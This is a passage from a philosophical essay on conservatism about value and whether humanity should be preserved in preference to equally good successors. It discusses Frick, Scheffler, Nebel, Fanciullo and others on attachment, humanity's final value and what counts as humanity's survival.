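A conservative about value can answer that the reason to sustain jazz depends on jazz existing. There was no jazz to cherish in 1550, so nobody then failed to respond to its value. Now that jazz exists, musicians can keep it going or let it die. The same is true of humanity, since few people regret that *Homo sapiens* didn't appear 100,000 years sooner.

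Lenman could reply that this describes our different attitudes to beginnings and endings without justifying them. O'Brien's Mirrored Histories case is a partial response. If it is reasonable to prefer the history in which the painting begins late to the one in which it ends early, then late beginnings and early endings are not equivalent. But someone indifferent between the two histories will probably find Lenman's question unanswered.

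### How long humanity should last

In *A good exit*, Handfield considers whether it is better in itself for a species to last longer. He compares a population the size of New York City's that dies out fairly soon with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. For example, the first might have 8 million people at any one time and last 1,000 years, while the second has 200,000 and lasts 40,000 years. If everyone lives to 80, both histories contain 100 million lives. Handfield stipulates that each life in one history can be paired with an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either history, and concludes that a species' longevity has no intrinsic value.

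Many people will agree with Handfield about this case, but he compares complete histories before either population exists, and Frick's conservative reason applies only to what already exists. Suppose instead that the 8 million are already alive. They can either keep up their numbers and die out after 1,000 years, or have fewer children and last for 40,000, again with 100 million equally good lives in total. Premise 2 implies that they have a reason to choose the longer history. Someone who is still indifferent has a reason to doubt premise 2, at least as it applies to humanity.

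Handfield considers an analogy with individual lives. Mozart died young after composing an enormous amount, while Haydn produced a comparable body of work over a much longer life. Other things being equal, Haydn's may seem the better life, perhaps because there is a proper span for a human being. Handfield quotes Lenman's reason for thinking that humanity has no such span. The present will seem to have been the childhood of the species if people go on for many thousands of years, and its old age if they disappear tomorrow. Calling the present our childhood just means that it came early, unless we have a grand theory of where history is heading.

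We can let the tide take a sandcastle because we know roughly how long sandcastles last, and a symphony is complete when its last movement ends. If Lenman is right that humanity has no proper span, it is never complete in this way. We then can't call an early extinction tragic in the way that a child's death is, but nobody can defend an extinction by saying that humanity has lasted as long as it should. Forests and languages have no natural term either, and people who value them usually want them to continue for as long as they are in good condition.

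Handfield points out that the universe will be habitable for only a finite time, so the alternative to extinction is always a later extinction. But everything else people preserve will also end eventually. A restorer knows that the wall a fresco is painted on will fall down one day, and still has a reason to repair the fresco.

### A monument and a forest

Finneron-Burns raises a different problem for Frick's reply about rhinos. Frick says that cherishing a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. But humanity, understood as all human beings taken together, can't have more instances, because people living on several planets would still make up one humanity. So Frick must mean the value of individual humans. Respecting that value then doesn't commit us to creating more humans, and if nobody creates more, humanity dies out. Frick confirmed to Finneron-Burns that he doesn't intend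 this conclusion.

She illustrates the problem with the Great Sphinx of Giza. We can value the Sphinx and want it to last without wanting a second one. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless new trees replace the old ones. Someone who wants to preserve a forest must therefore want new trees, even if they don't want another forest.

Frick can accept the comparison. Cherishing something commits us to supplying whatever it needs to continue, but not to wanting it to be bigger. A forester can replace dead trees without wanting a larger forest. Restorers have been adding blocks to the Sphinx's body since antiquity, and nobody thinks this commits them to carving another Sphinx. Humanity also needs new material, in the form of new people, though it needs them constantly. Frick's reason therefore supports having enough children for humanity to continue, but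 not having as many as possible.

Finneron-Burns thinks that if humanity is something greater than individual people, Frick must explain how to prolong it without creating more humans. It isn't clear why, since a choir is also something more than its present singers, and it lasts by recruiting new ones. Frick claims only that the value of humanity is not a reason to have more and more children, not that we could sustain humanity without having any.

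She also asks how many people there must be for humanity to continue. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. Humans still exist, but she thinks humanity is over. No exact number of people marks the point where humanity ends, just as no exact number of trees makes a forest. This vagueness matters little in practice, because a generation that wanted humanity to last would aim well above any plausible minimum.

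A forester can plant a tree purely for the forest's sake, but a child will have a life of its own, which could go badly. Finneron-Burns observes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. For instance, people might have to suffer great losses to avert a climate catastrophe that threatened extinction. Frick's reason therefore can't be our only consideration in deciding whether to create people, and he accepts that the prospect of very bad lives can defeat it.

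### Whether humanity has final value

Frick largely assumes premise 1. The capacities he lists make humanity sound admirable, but they have also made its worst acts possible. Slave traders relied on navigation, contracts, bookkeeping and insurance, and forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, after keeping many of them in crowded sheds. An impartial list of humanity's distinctive capacities would have to include organised cruelty.

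One objection based on this record is that humanity does more harm than good. Mogensen notes that the case for reducing the risk of extinction depends largely on whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, and he doesn't treat the answer as obvious. But a thing can have final value and still cause harm. Suppose the boiler of a beautiful old theatre is poisoning the neighbourhood. The owners should replace the boiler. If that were impossible, it might be right to demolish the theatre, but they would still lose something worth keeping. Much of the harm people do could likewise be stopped without ending humanity. Cohen's exemption for injustice also suggests keeping what is valuable and ending what is unjust.

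A more serious objection is that cruelty is part of what humanity is like, not merely one of its effects. We count cruelty against a person's character even if the victims escape unharmed. If humanity's value depends on its character, its record might show that it isn't worth cherishing. However, humanity doesn't have a single character. It included the people who ran the slave trade, the people they enslaved, and those who campaigned for abolition. Humanity is more like a body of literature than a person, and a body of literature can be worth preserving for its best parts even though much of it is vile.

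Whether this saves premise 1 depends on how much the premise requires. If a thing has final value only when the good in it exceeds the bad, we would need to add up the good and bad in human history, and nobody knows how to do that. Conservatism about value requires only that humanity has enough in it to be worth cherishing. That is easier to believe, though it is still a judgement humans are making about themselves.

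A thought experiment can remove some of this partiality. Imagine that astronomers discover a species on another planet with languages, music, mathematics and a history as violent as ours. The species is dying out painlessly because of a change in its sun's light, and its members don't much mind. We could easily shield them from it. If we think there is some reason to do so, apart from how happy their descendants would be, we are attributing final value to a species other than our own, despite its record. Many people would probably judge this way, but it is not absurd to feel that nothing would be lost if such a species died out.

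Anyone who accepts premise 1 should be careful about what they take to have the value. Clifton examines the view that postponing extinction matters because it ensures that rational activity continues somewhere. He argues that this view faces objections similar to those against the utilitarian view, but even stronger. For example, our reason to make people rational is not a reason to create more rational people, just as a school's reason to teach its pupils to think is not a reason for anyone to produce more pupils.

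Frick can avoid this objection by distinguishing humanity from the capacities that make it valuable. Similarly, a painting's composition can explain why we should preserve the painting without giving us a reason to produce more well-composed paintings. If we had to sustain rational activity itself rather than humanity, successors could do that as well as we can, and we would have no reason to prefer the human future.

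### Fanciullo's objection to adding a value to welfare

Finneron-Burns describes a world she calls Hell on Earth, in which every human lives a wretched life. Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns thinks he should therefore accept that extinction would not be bad in this case, either because humanity would already have ended or because it would have lost its value.

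In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) uses less extreme cases to object to any view on which the goodness of humanity's future includes something beyond the welfare of future people, such as humanity's final value. He contrasts such views with the welfare aggregation view, on which the goodness of the future is just the total welfare of the lives in it.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future lives. A life barely worth living counts for 1, a life barely not worth living counts for −1, and extinction counts for 0. Suppose also that humanity's continued existence adds a value of 100.

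| Lives barely worth living | Lives barely not worth living | Total welfare | Total with humanity's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

Fanciullo expects nearly everyone to agree that the future in the top row is better than extinction and the one in the bottom row is worse. Somewhere between these rows, the future must stop being better than extinction. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when total welfare reaches 0. If humanity's value is 100, it happens at 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between 100 and other values, such as 50 or 300.

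The defender could say that humanity's value never compensates for negative total welfare, so even the future with 499 good lives is no better than extinction. Then humanity's value in this example can be at most 2, the difference between one person's life being barely worth living and falling just short of that. Fanciullo thinks a value that small is hardly worth arguing for.

He also considers the reply that some of these futures are imprecisely equal in value to extinction. Two things are imprecisely equal when neither is better but they are not exactly as good as each other. Einstein and Bach, for example, may be imprecisely equal in genius. If they were exactly equal, one more paper would have made Einstein the greater genius, which seems wrong. Imprecise equality would explain why the middle rows are hard to judge. But the bottom row is clearly worse than extinction, so the defender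 still has to say where the imprecise equality ends.

Fanciullo admits that none of this proves that humanity lacks final value, because there may be a correct figure that we can't discover. But he thinks our inability to find it should make us suspicious, since the welfare aggregation view gives a definite answer in every case.

That contrast is less sharp than it looks. The numbers in the table depend on assumptions about which lives are worth living and how much misery cancels a given amount of happiness. Applying the welfare aggregation view requires answers to those questions too, and no principle supplies them. No one can say how many headaches it would be worth enduring to save a Vermeer either, but few people conclude that the painting doesn't matter.

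A defender of humanity's value can also make it conditional on total welfare not being negative. The future with 499 good lives then scores −2 and is worse than extinction, and the view needs no arbitrary cut-off below zero. Fanciullo's *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) accepts that many views of this kind may escape the earlier objections entirely, and that those objections apply to views on which humanity's value is unconditional. A conditional value could also be large, such as 5,000 units whenever the condition is met. It would rarely change whether extinction was worse than survival, but it could greatly change how much worse, and so how much people should give up to prevent it. The drawback is a sudden jump, since if total welfare were exactly zero, making a single life slightly worse would remove all 5,000 units.

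Fanciullo's objections assume that humanity's final value is an amount we add to the goodness of the future. If it is, Frick's argument can't favour the human future over the successor future, because the two totals are stipulated to be equal, so the successors' own final value would have to make up for the loss of ours. Frick can answer as Bader suggested Cohen should, by treating humanity's value as a reason to keep humanity in existence rather than as part of the total. Fanciullo's question about amounts then becomes a question about how strong that reason is, since we would still have to judge how many bad lives it takes to defeat it.

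## Attachment to humanity and humanity's own good as reasons to preserve it

Frick assumes that people who respond properly to a thing's final value will normally care that it survives. But someone could accept that humanity is valuable and still ask why that is a reason to preserve it. Two versions of conservatism about value offer an explanation. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that the reason comes from our attachment to the things we value, while Nebel argues that it comes from what is good for those things.

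### Valuing a thing and believing it valuable

A person can find opera boring and still believe it is valuable. On Scheffler's account, to value opera she must also be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, so that the closure of an opera house would distress her. She must also see herself as having reasons to act on its behalf that she doesn't have for other equally valuable things. Similarly, people who value a rug that has been in their family for generations see a reason to look after it that they don't see for every antique rug.

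Nebel calls the resulting view attitudinal conservatism: if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something equally or more valuable could replace it. Valuing something involves seeing ourselves as having reasons to cherish and preserve it, among other responses. If the thing is worth valuing, we are right that we have those reasons.

The bias towards existing things comes from what attachment requires. Scheffler thinks we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and that we can't be acquainted with something that has never existed. A couple can look forward to having a second child, but they can't yet love that child as they love their first. So even if we would come to value a replacement as much as the original, we don't yet value it when we have to choose. This explains the bias without assuming that the original has any extra value.

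It also explains why we don't mind exchanging one pleasant sensation for a better one, since we are seldom attached to a particular sensation. But we may be attached to a kind of pleasure. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure while becoming better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. Even if they felt better overall, the loss would be regrettable.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler suggested an almost conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to be preserved. Cholbi (2015) doubts this in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, because people can value childhood as a stage of life without wanting to remain children for ever. Cholbi finds the reverse connection more plausible, because it would be puzzling to want to preserve a thing without seeing any value in it. But a consequentialist can accept that too, and preserve things only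 to produce more value.

Scheffler could reply that childhood, like a symphony, has a natural end, and that valuing it means not wanting it to end too soon. Parents who value their daughter's childhood would be dismayed if she had to go to work at age eight. This reply, like Frick's argument, treats the connection between valuing and preserving as one that normally holds but has exceptions. Scheffler therefore also has to show that humanity isn't one of the exceptions.

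### Four reasons for caring about future generations

Scheffler thinks that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good. Nobody is acquainted with people who don't exist yet, but he argues that we are already attached to humanity and to many human activities, which can continue only if there are future people. A teacher who loves a village school, for example, wants it to have pupils in 50 years' time without being attached to any of those pupils.

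In her review of Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the four kinds of reason he gives for caring about future generations. Reasons of love come from attachment to humanity itself, whose destruction would distress us much as a threat to a loved person would. Reasons of valuation come from attachment to things that would disappear with humanity, such as beautiful singing, friendship and family celebrations.

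Reasons of interest arise because many of our activities would lose much of their value if humanity were about to end. A scientist working on a treatment that will take 60 years to develop has an interest in there being patients to receive it. But she has that interest partly because she already cares about people who will live after her. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations depend on us for a habitable planet, and we depend on them for the value of our long-term projects. We would not depend on them in this way if we were not attached to such projects.

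Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, suggest that love of humanity is arguably the fundamental reason to care about future generations, because the other reasons presuppose that we already care what happens after our deaths. The other reasons also favour a human future less clearly, since nonhuman successors could sing and could finish many of our projects. But Meijers and Wolters observe that if everything rests on love of humanity, we need to know whether we are right to love it.

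### Greaves's criticism

Greaves raises the same question. Utilitarians argue that future people should matter to us because they matter. Scheffler points out that they already matter to us, but Greaves regards this as a description of our psychology, which may help persuade people to act but doesn't do much to justify their concern. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations, and is told that we love humanity, can ask why we should love humanity, which is not a very different question.

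Scheffler can answer that attachment gives us reasons only when its object is worth valuing, so devotion to a worthless cause gives a person no reasons. On this reading, humanity's value justifies our attachment, and the attachment explains why we have a special reason to preserve humanity rather than create something else. This is a good answer, but it means Scheffler needs Frick's first premise, that humanity has final value, as much as Frick does.

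Greaves also thinks that reasons of interest are either self-interested or redundant. If they are self-interested, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much attention when so much else is at stake. On an estimate she calls fairly conservative, there will be 10^16 future people if humanity avoids premature extinction. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.00001% would then mean a billion fewer lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^−7 = 10^9). Compared with that, it hardly matters whether our own work feels worthwhile. Scheffler denies that he means self-interest, since we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing to whatever makes those generations matter.

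She concludes that Scheffler has exaggerated his distance from utilitarianism. Utilitarians can say that we have reasons to protect future people without claiming that we have a duty to do so, and they can welcome love of humanity as a motive. On the reading she finds most charitable, we love humanity and value the things it would carry on because we recognise that future generations matter.

This reading doesn't fit the choice between the human future and the successor future. If the human future would contain 10^16 good lives, the successor future would contain lives just as good in total, so people whose love of humanity merely reflected the importance of future lives would have no reason to prefer either future. Scheffler's reasons of love do favour the human future, because people who love something aren't content with an equally good substitute. Utilitarians may think this preference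 is unjustified, but they can't claim it as part of their own view.

Even if attachment gives us reasons, they may be weak. Meijers and Wolters imagine an elaborate argument that people in rich countries have reasons, based on their own values and attachments, to prevent global poverty. Such reasons probably exist, but they are trivial compared with the badness of poverty itself. The analogy is persuasive if nothing would come after humanity, because extinction would then prevent a vast amount of good. It is less persuasive if successors would bring about the same amount of good, because the other reasons to prevent extinction would then be much weaker.

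### Things that nobody is attached to

Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism is incomplete. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong of him to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it, even to make way for things he does value. On his view, harm to the people who value such things cannot always explain why their loss should be prevented. Suppose you would lose something worth 10 units to you and then grow attached to a replacement worth 11. The exchange would be slightly good for you overall, so a bystander could not justify preventing it as a way to protect you from harm, but Nebel thinks the bystander should still prevent it if they easily can.

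Some valuable things have nobody attached to them. There could be great works of art that no one appreciates, and there are planets and perhaps patches of wilderness that no human has ever touched. If valuing a thing requires acquaintance with it, we can't value a wilderness that nobody has seen. Yet we seem to have reason not to destroy such a wilderness to make way for a slightly more beautiful one.

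Attachment to things in the past raises a different problem. People care about parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If we can be acquainted only with things that exist now, these people must be attached to their thoughts about the past rather than to the past itself. But we also have thoughts about things that have never existed. If attachment to a thought could give us a reason to restore a lost thing, it could equally give us a reason to create a new one, and attachment would no longer explain why existing things should take priority.

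The main difficulty with applying attitudinal conservatism to humanity is that it gives an impartial observer no reason to prefer the human future. What Cohen called personal valuing has the same difficulty.

### Quigley on the pain of losing attachments

Quigley defends a broader version of Scheffler's view that replaces acquaintance with familiarity. Familiarity comes in degrees. Someone who spends weeks rebuilding a car's engine becomes very familiar with it, while someone absorbed in work may live in a house for years and form little attachment to it. We stay familiar with a childhood home after its demolition, so we can still want it back.

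In special cases we can become attached to something that has never existed. Quigley thinks that if a person has spent years designing her dream home, it would clearly be better to build her that house than a very different one that was slightly more valuable. Nebel regards this similarity between the past and the merely possible as a problem for attitudinal conservatism. Quigley accepts it, arguing that we usually become familiar with existing things much more easily than with imagined ones.

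Quigley thinks attachments matter morally because severing them is painful. People grieve for what they have lost, and only later become open to a replacement. One could model the bias as a multiplier, with a familiar thing counting for, say, 1.2 times its actual value. Suppose a town's old theatre and the one that has just replaced it are each worth 100. The old theatre counts for 120 and the new one for 100, so the townspeople have reason to restore the old one. Twenty years later, the multiplier might be 1.05 for the old theatre and 1.15 for the new one, so they should keep the new one.

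Quigley responds to Nebel's example of remote planets by arguing that concern for them isn't part of the ordinary conservative disposition that Cohen wanted to explain. Most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a stronger claim to our concern than a planet. Quigley is probably right about the disposition. But we might have reason to leave a distant planet alone even if few people care about it, and Quigley grants that the reply doesn't refute Nebel's own view.

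On Quigley's account, attachments matter because losing them hurts, so we can count that pain along with the other good and bad effects of a change. Quigley accepts this and concludes that conservatism and maximising value don't ultimately conflict. But the human future and the successor future contain the same total good after we have counted any grief that the last generation feels, so the pain of losing attachments can't give us a further reason to prefer the human future.

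### Glover's drug

In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make people infertile but so happy that they would not mind being childless. He asked whether it would be wrong for everyone now alive to take it and become the last generation.

People can be happy without children and still want humanity to continue. We can test how much depends on attachment by supposing that the drug also removes people's love of humanity and their interest in projects that outlast them.

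Attitudinal conservatism still gives people a reason not to take this drug. Before they take it, they love humanity, so they have reason not to do something that would end it. They have this reason even though they would no longer care afterwards. Parents would likewise have reason to refuse a pill that made them indifferent to whether their child lived or died, however cheerful they would be afterwards.

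The result is different if the choice comes later. Suppose somebody has already put the drug in the water supply, and the last generation then discovers a cure for the infertility. Nobody loves humanity any more, so the reasons of love are gone. The other three kinds are gone too, because people no longer care whether singing or science continues after them. Attitudinal conservatism therefore gives this generation no reason to use the cure. If we think they do have a reason to continue humanity, it must come from something other than their attachments.

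The drug is an even bigger problem for Quigley's version, because it ends people's attachments without pain. Quigley justifies the conservative disposition mainly by the contentment it brings, and the people who take the drug are perfectly content. Quigley allows that accepting the given might also be valuable in itself. If so, there may be something bad about people who take the drug to end their attachments, but not about people who drink it unknowingly.

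Meijers and Wolters report that Scheffler accepts that we also have weaker reasons to protect future generations that don't depend on attachment. Fanciullo interprets these reasons as coming from the value of humanity itself. On that interpretation, they would apply to the contented last generation, but they are very similar to Frick's reason. Attachment then strengthens the reason to preserve humanity for those who love it, but isn't the only source of that reason.

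### What is good for a thing

Nebel looks for a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. He distinguishes two kinds of value. Something has what he calls status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. Status-value isn't a quantity for us to increase. The other is a thing's own good, meaning how well things go for it. A person's good can increase or decrease, but different people's good can't be combined into the good of one larger person.

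If something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for it. According to object-affecting conservatism, we have reason to preserve such a thing when and because its preservation is good for it, even if we could replace it with something equally worth caring about. Survival might be good for the Nazi Party, but the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so the view gives us no reason to preserve it. The view also excludes pleasure, because we care about pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it.

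The preference for existing things follows from a principle that many philosophers accept on other grounds, which is that it can't be better for a person to come into existence than never to exist. One argument is that if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

Suppose Ann has 40 good years ahead of her, but could die now and make way for Ben, who would have 45. Ann would lose 40 years by dying, but nobody would lose 45 years if she lived, because Ben would never exist. Object-affecting conservatism gives us a reason to preserve Ann for her own sake, and there is no matching reason to create Ben for his. Someone who only adds up good years should instead prefer that Ben replace Ann.

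Nebel argues that ceasing to exist can be worse for Ann even if never existing can't be, because when we say death is bad for her, we are comparing a shorter life with a longer one, and she exists in both. Similarly, he argues, a friendship can go better if it lasts than if it ends early, even though it isn't badly off after it ends.

Object-affecting conservatism also helps explain how long we should preserve different things. It may be bad for a pavement drawing if someone erases it before the artist intends it to fade, but it need not be good for the drawing to last for ever. Nebel is inclined to think that things can be good or bad for a drawing. Many people will doubt this, and he accepts that others may limit his view to sentient beings. Quigley wonders why the principle should count as conservative. If an ecosystem is worth caring about for its own sake, we might instead say that it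 has moral rights, or some weaker moral claim on us.

### Whether humanity has a good of its own

Nebel doesn't apply his view to humanity in the article. If only individual people have a good, his view gives us a strong reason not to kill anyone to make room for successors. But nobody dies early in the successor future. The later humans who would have been born never exist, and the principle that protects Ann from replacement by Ben also implies that their absence isn't bad for them. The view then gives us no reason to continue humanity for their sake.

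We might still have a reason that concerns the dead. Fanciullo describes Beard and Kaczmarek's argument that we would wrong past people if we let humanity end, because some of them made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the species. Those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. If events after people die can be good or bad for them, humanity's survival could be good for those who made the sacrifices. But this reason depends on what particular people did and hoped for, and it could be weaker where later generations have already enjoyed the benefits of those sacrifices.

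A more general reason to preserve humanity requires it to have a good of its own, and people often speak as if it did. Finneron-Burns discusses Ord's claim that extinction would destroy "our potential". She is 40, can expect to live about 43 more years, and doubts she will make any scientific discoveries in that time. The potential Ord has in mind therefore can't be hers, and seems to belong to something that continues while individual people come and go. But something can continue in this way without having a good of its own, as a river does while its water changes.

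When people talk about the good of humanity, they don't seem to mean the long existence, large population and adaptability that Sandler and Crane thought might be good for a species. In a case that Finneron-Burns calls the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science. The species might remain numerous and well adapted, but many people would say that something terrible had happened to humanity.

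The virus is also bad for the people who lose their abilities. To set this harm aside, suppose their distant descendants never have these abilities and live as contentedly as healthy animals. It is hard to say that any of these descendants has suffered a loss, but humanity still seems to be doing much worse than before. This is some evidence that humanity has a good of its own. But we could also say that the world is less valuable without art and science, without saying that this is bad for humanity.

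If humanity has a good, the most plausible candidate is what people achieve together over time. Finneron-Burns quotes Derek Parfit's account of people who think that achievements in the arts, the sciences and moral progress matter most, and that the highest achievements are still to come. On this view, a longer history would usually be better for humanity, much as a longer life is usually better for a person. But another 10,000 years of tyranny and stagnation might make humanity's history worse, and object-affecting conservatism would then give us no reason to prolong it.

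It is still unclear what makes these achievements good for humanity, rather than simply good. Ann has a point of view from which her life can go well or badly. Sharpening is good for a knife because it serves the knife's purpose, and water is good for an oak because the tree needs it to be healthy. Humanity has no single point of view, and nobody made it for a purpose, unless God did. If humanity has anything like health, it seems to be biological success, which the species could still have after the Stupid Virus.

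Nebel also mentions Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that human wants determine what is good for inanimate objects that nobody made. If we extended this view to humanity, survival would be good for it only if people wanted it to survive. The contented last generation would again have no reason to continue humanity.

A friendship may be a better comparison. It has no point of view, but most people understand what it means for a betrayal to be bad for the friendship, largely because they know what friends gain from each other. If humanity's good similarly depends on how human lives go, little of it may be left once we have counted the good of each person. And if we can't say what humanity's good consists in, the claim that survival is good for humanity may just mean that humanity ought to survive, which is what we were trying to explain. Object-affecting conservatism therefore gives a much clearer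 reason to preserve existing people than to preserve humanity.

### The three versions compared

Existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism could all be true, because each describes one kind of reason to preserve something. But they differ on whether to restore something that has been lost. Suppose humanity has died out and its successors could bring it back only by giving up their own place in the world. Under existential conservatism, there is reason to favour the successors, because they exist and humanity doesn't. Under attitudinal conservatism, only those who are attached to humanity have a reason to favour it.

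Nebel thinks that his version of conservatism might give us reason to restore something if its resumed existence would be good for it, but we might also have reason not to destroy whatever had replaced it. Quigley objects that this doesn't explain why we should prefer the original, since it has already suffered the harm of destruction and the replacement has not yet done so.

The versions also differ over whether we have reason now to ensure that humanity exists in, say, 100,000 years. Existential conservatism implies that we do, provided that humanity is the kind of thing that should last that long and would still be the same thing. Attachment may be a less reliable source of such a reason, because we love humanity as we know it, and its later way of life may be very unfamiliar. Each generation could still have a reason to sustain humanity for the next. Object-affecting conservatism doesn't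 require familiarity, so it gives us a reason now if existing that long would be good for humanity.

| Case | Existential conservatism | Attitudinal conservatism | Object-affecting conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A last generation that does not care about humanity | They have reason to continue humanity | They have no reason from attachment | They have reason if humanity has a good of its own |
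| Replacement by equally good successors | There is reason to keep humanity | Those attached to humanity have reason to keep it | There is reason not to kill existing people, and reason to keep humanity if it has a good of its own |
| Restoring humanity after extinction | There is no reason to restore humanity, but there is reason to keep its successors | Only those attached to humanity have reason to restore it | There may be reason to restore humanity, but also reason to keep its successors |
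| Survival in the remote future | There is reason to ensure it for as long as humanity should last | There is reason to ensure it, but perhaps a weaker one as humanity becomes less familiar | There is reason to ensure it if such a long existence would be good for humanity |

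## How much humanity could change and still be preserved

Humanity has already changed a great deal. Twelve thousand years ago there were a few million people, none of them could write, and nearly all lived by hunting and gathering. Any reason to keep humanity going for another 100,000 years must allow for some change, so we need a way to tell which changes would amount to losing it.

Cohen wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". On his view, we fail to conserve a thing if we change it so much that it loses its organising self-conception, the shared understanding of what it is and what it is for. One version of his essay describes a fictional college that exists to teach undergraduates and has no doctoral students. New professors want to admit some to improve the undergraduate teaching. An older professor replies that catering only to undergraduates is part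 of the college's identity. With doctoral students, the college would keep its buildings, staff and name, so in the ordinary sense it would still exist. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies 2017) gives a similar example about a person. Someone who woke up one day no longer caring about the people and commitments that had mattered most to her would in one sense no longer be herself.

This idea is hard to apply to humanity, which has no statutes or governing body and whose members have never agreed about what it is. In 1800 most Europeans believed that God had created human beings separately from the other animals. By 1900 many believed that humans and apes had common ancestors. This was a very large change in self-conception, but nobody thinks it ended humanity. If humanity has an organising self-conception, it must be vaguer, such as people's sense that they belong to a history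 that began before them and will continue after them.

### Generations that know nothing of one another

Near the end of *On the survival of humanity*, Frick describes a world without this sense of history, where no generation knows that there was an earlier one, so each starts from scratch. Frick thinks the species survives in this world but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Finneron-Burns suggests that the missing part is people's knowledge of, and connection with, those who live before and after them.

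The people in Frick's world might still do quite well. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children around 1980, the pupils developed a sign language that nobody had taught them. A generation that inherited nothing might likewise develop a language, songs and some knowledge of plants. But it couldn't have anything that takes longer than a lifetime to build, including most of science and mathematics.

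Real interruptions have been much less complete. After the Mycenaean palaces fell, around 1200 BC, the Greeks went without writing for some 400 years. They still handed on their language, their gods and their crafts, along with stories that later appeared in Homer. Humanity can apparently forget a great deal and remain the same thing. In Frick's world people hand on nothing but their genes, so none of them could act on his reason for sustaining humanity, because they would not know that there was anything to sustain.

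### Humans without humanity, and humanity without humans

Finneron-Burns uses four cases to test what we mean by "humanity". *Homo sapiens* survives in three of them. In one, the only people left are a couple who can never rebuild the population. In another, the Stupid Virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, Hell on Earth, everyone is miserable. No *Homo sapiens* are left in the fourth case, because everyone has uploaded their mind to a machine that reproduces the workings of their brain. The uploads keep their memories, values and consciousness, go on making discoveries, need to do very little work and feel no physical pain. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it ends in all four cases.

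Others define humanity more broadly. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Taken literally, this would include the descendants of raccoons if they became intelligent 30 million years after our extinction. Toby Ord includes human beings and any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, which would exclude the raccoons. He usually writes only about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. The table shows whether humanity continues under each definition.

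| Case | The species *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who cannot rebuild the population | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A virus that removes reason | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Universal misery | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Everyone uploaded | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generations that know nothing of one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |

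Bostrom thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population survived in misery, even though humanity as he defines it would still exist. The philosopher Sauchelli notes that writers on existential risk rarely specify whom they mean by "humanity" or "us". This leaves open whether "us" could include some AI systems, and whether we would be extinct if only those systems survived.

Bostrom and Ord want to pick out the kind of future worth protecting, so it makes sense for them to define humanity by the capacities they value. Conservatives about value want to know whether a particular thing still exists. They can't learn this from a definition based on capacities, just as they couldn't learn whether a painting is the original from a list of its good qualities.

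Finneron-Burns's definition suits conservatives better, but they should probably leave flourishing out of it. Suppose a world government keeps everyone wretched for 200 years and then collapses, and people's lives become good again. Under her definition, humanity ended when the misery began, and either it came back or a second humanity replaced it. It seems more natural to say that the same humanity went through a terrible time. Her definition also implies that people under the tyranny had no conservative reason to keep humanity going until things improved, because it no longer existed. Flourishing is better understood as part of what makes humanity worth preserving than as a condition of its existence.

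A conservative who wants our humanity to last also has to require that each generation learn from earlier ones, as the carpenters at Ise do. If successors grew people from our stored genomes long after we had died out, those people could have bodies, reason, culture and good lives, as could the generations in Frick's world. But in both cases they would inherit nothing except genes from the people before them.

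The requirement of human bodies is the most disputed part of the definition. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who includes it must explain why bodies matter apart from what people do with them. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the universe from what matters to us. Whether humans or machines write symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it can matter to us because we feel a kinship with other humans. This kinship gives humans a reason to care, but an impartial observer could ignore that reason.

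Finneron-Burns's requirement implies that if people survive being uploaded, humanity could become extinct without anyone having died. This is odd but not contradictory, since a football club can fold while all its players are alive. She also holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out. Conservatives needn't go that far, because they can think it very good that the uploads exist and still regard humanity as lost.

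### Enhancing human beings

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) ask whether Cohen's view gives us a reason not to enhance ourselves with drugs and genetic changes that would raise intelligence, lift mood, strengthen empathy, lengthen life or help couples stay in love. Cohen thought it did. He would not have wanted to use genetics to eliminate all our bad traits, such as envy, because they are part of what makes human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish.

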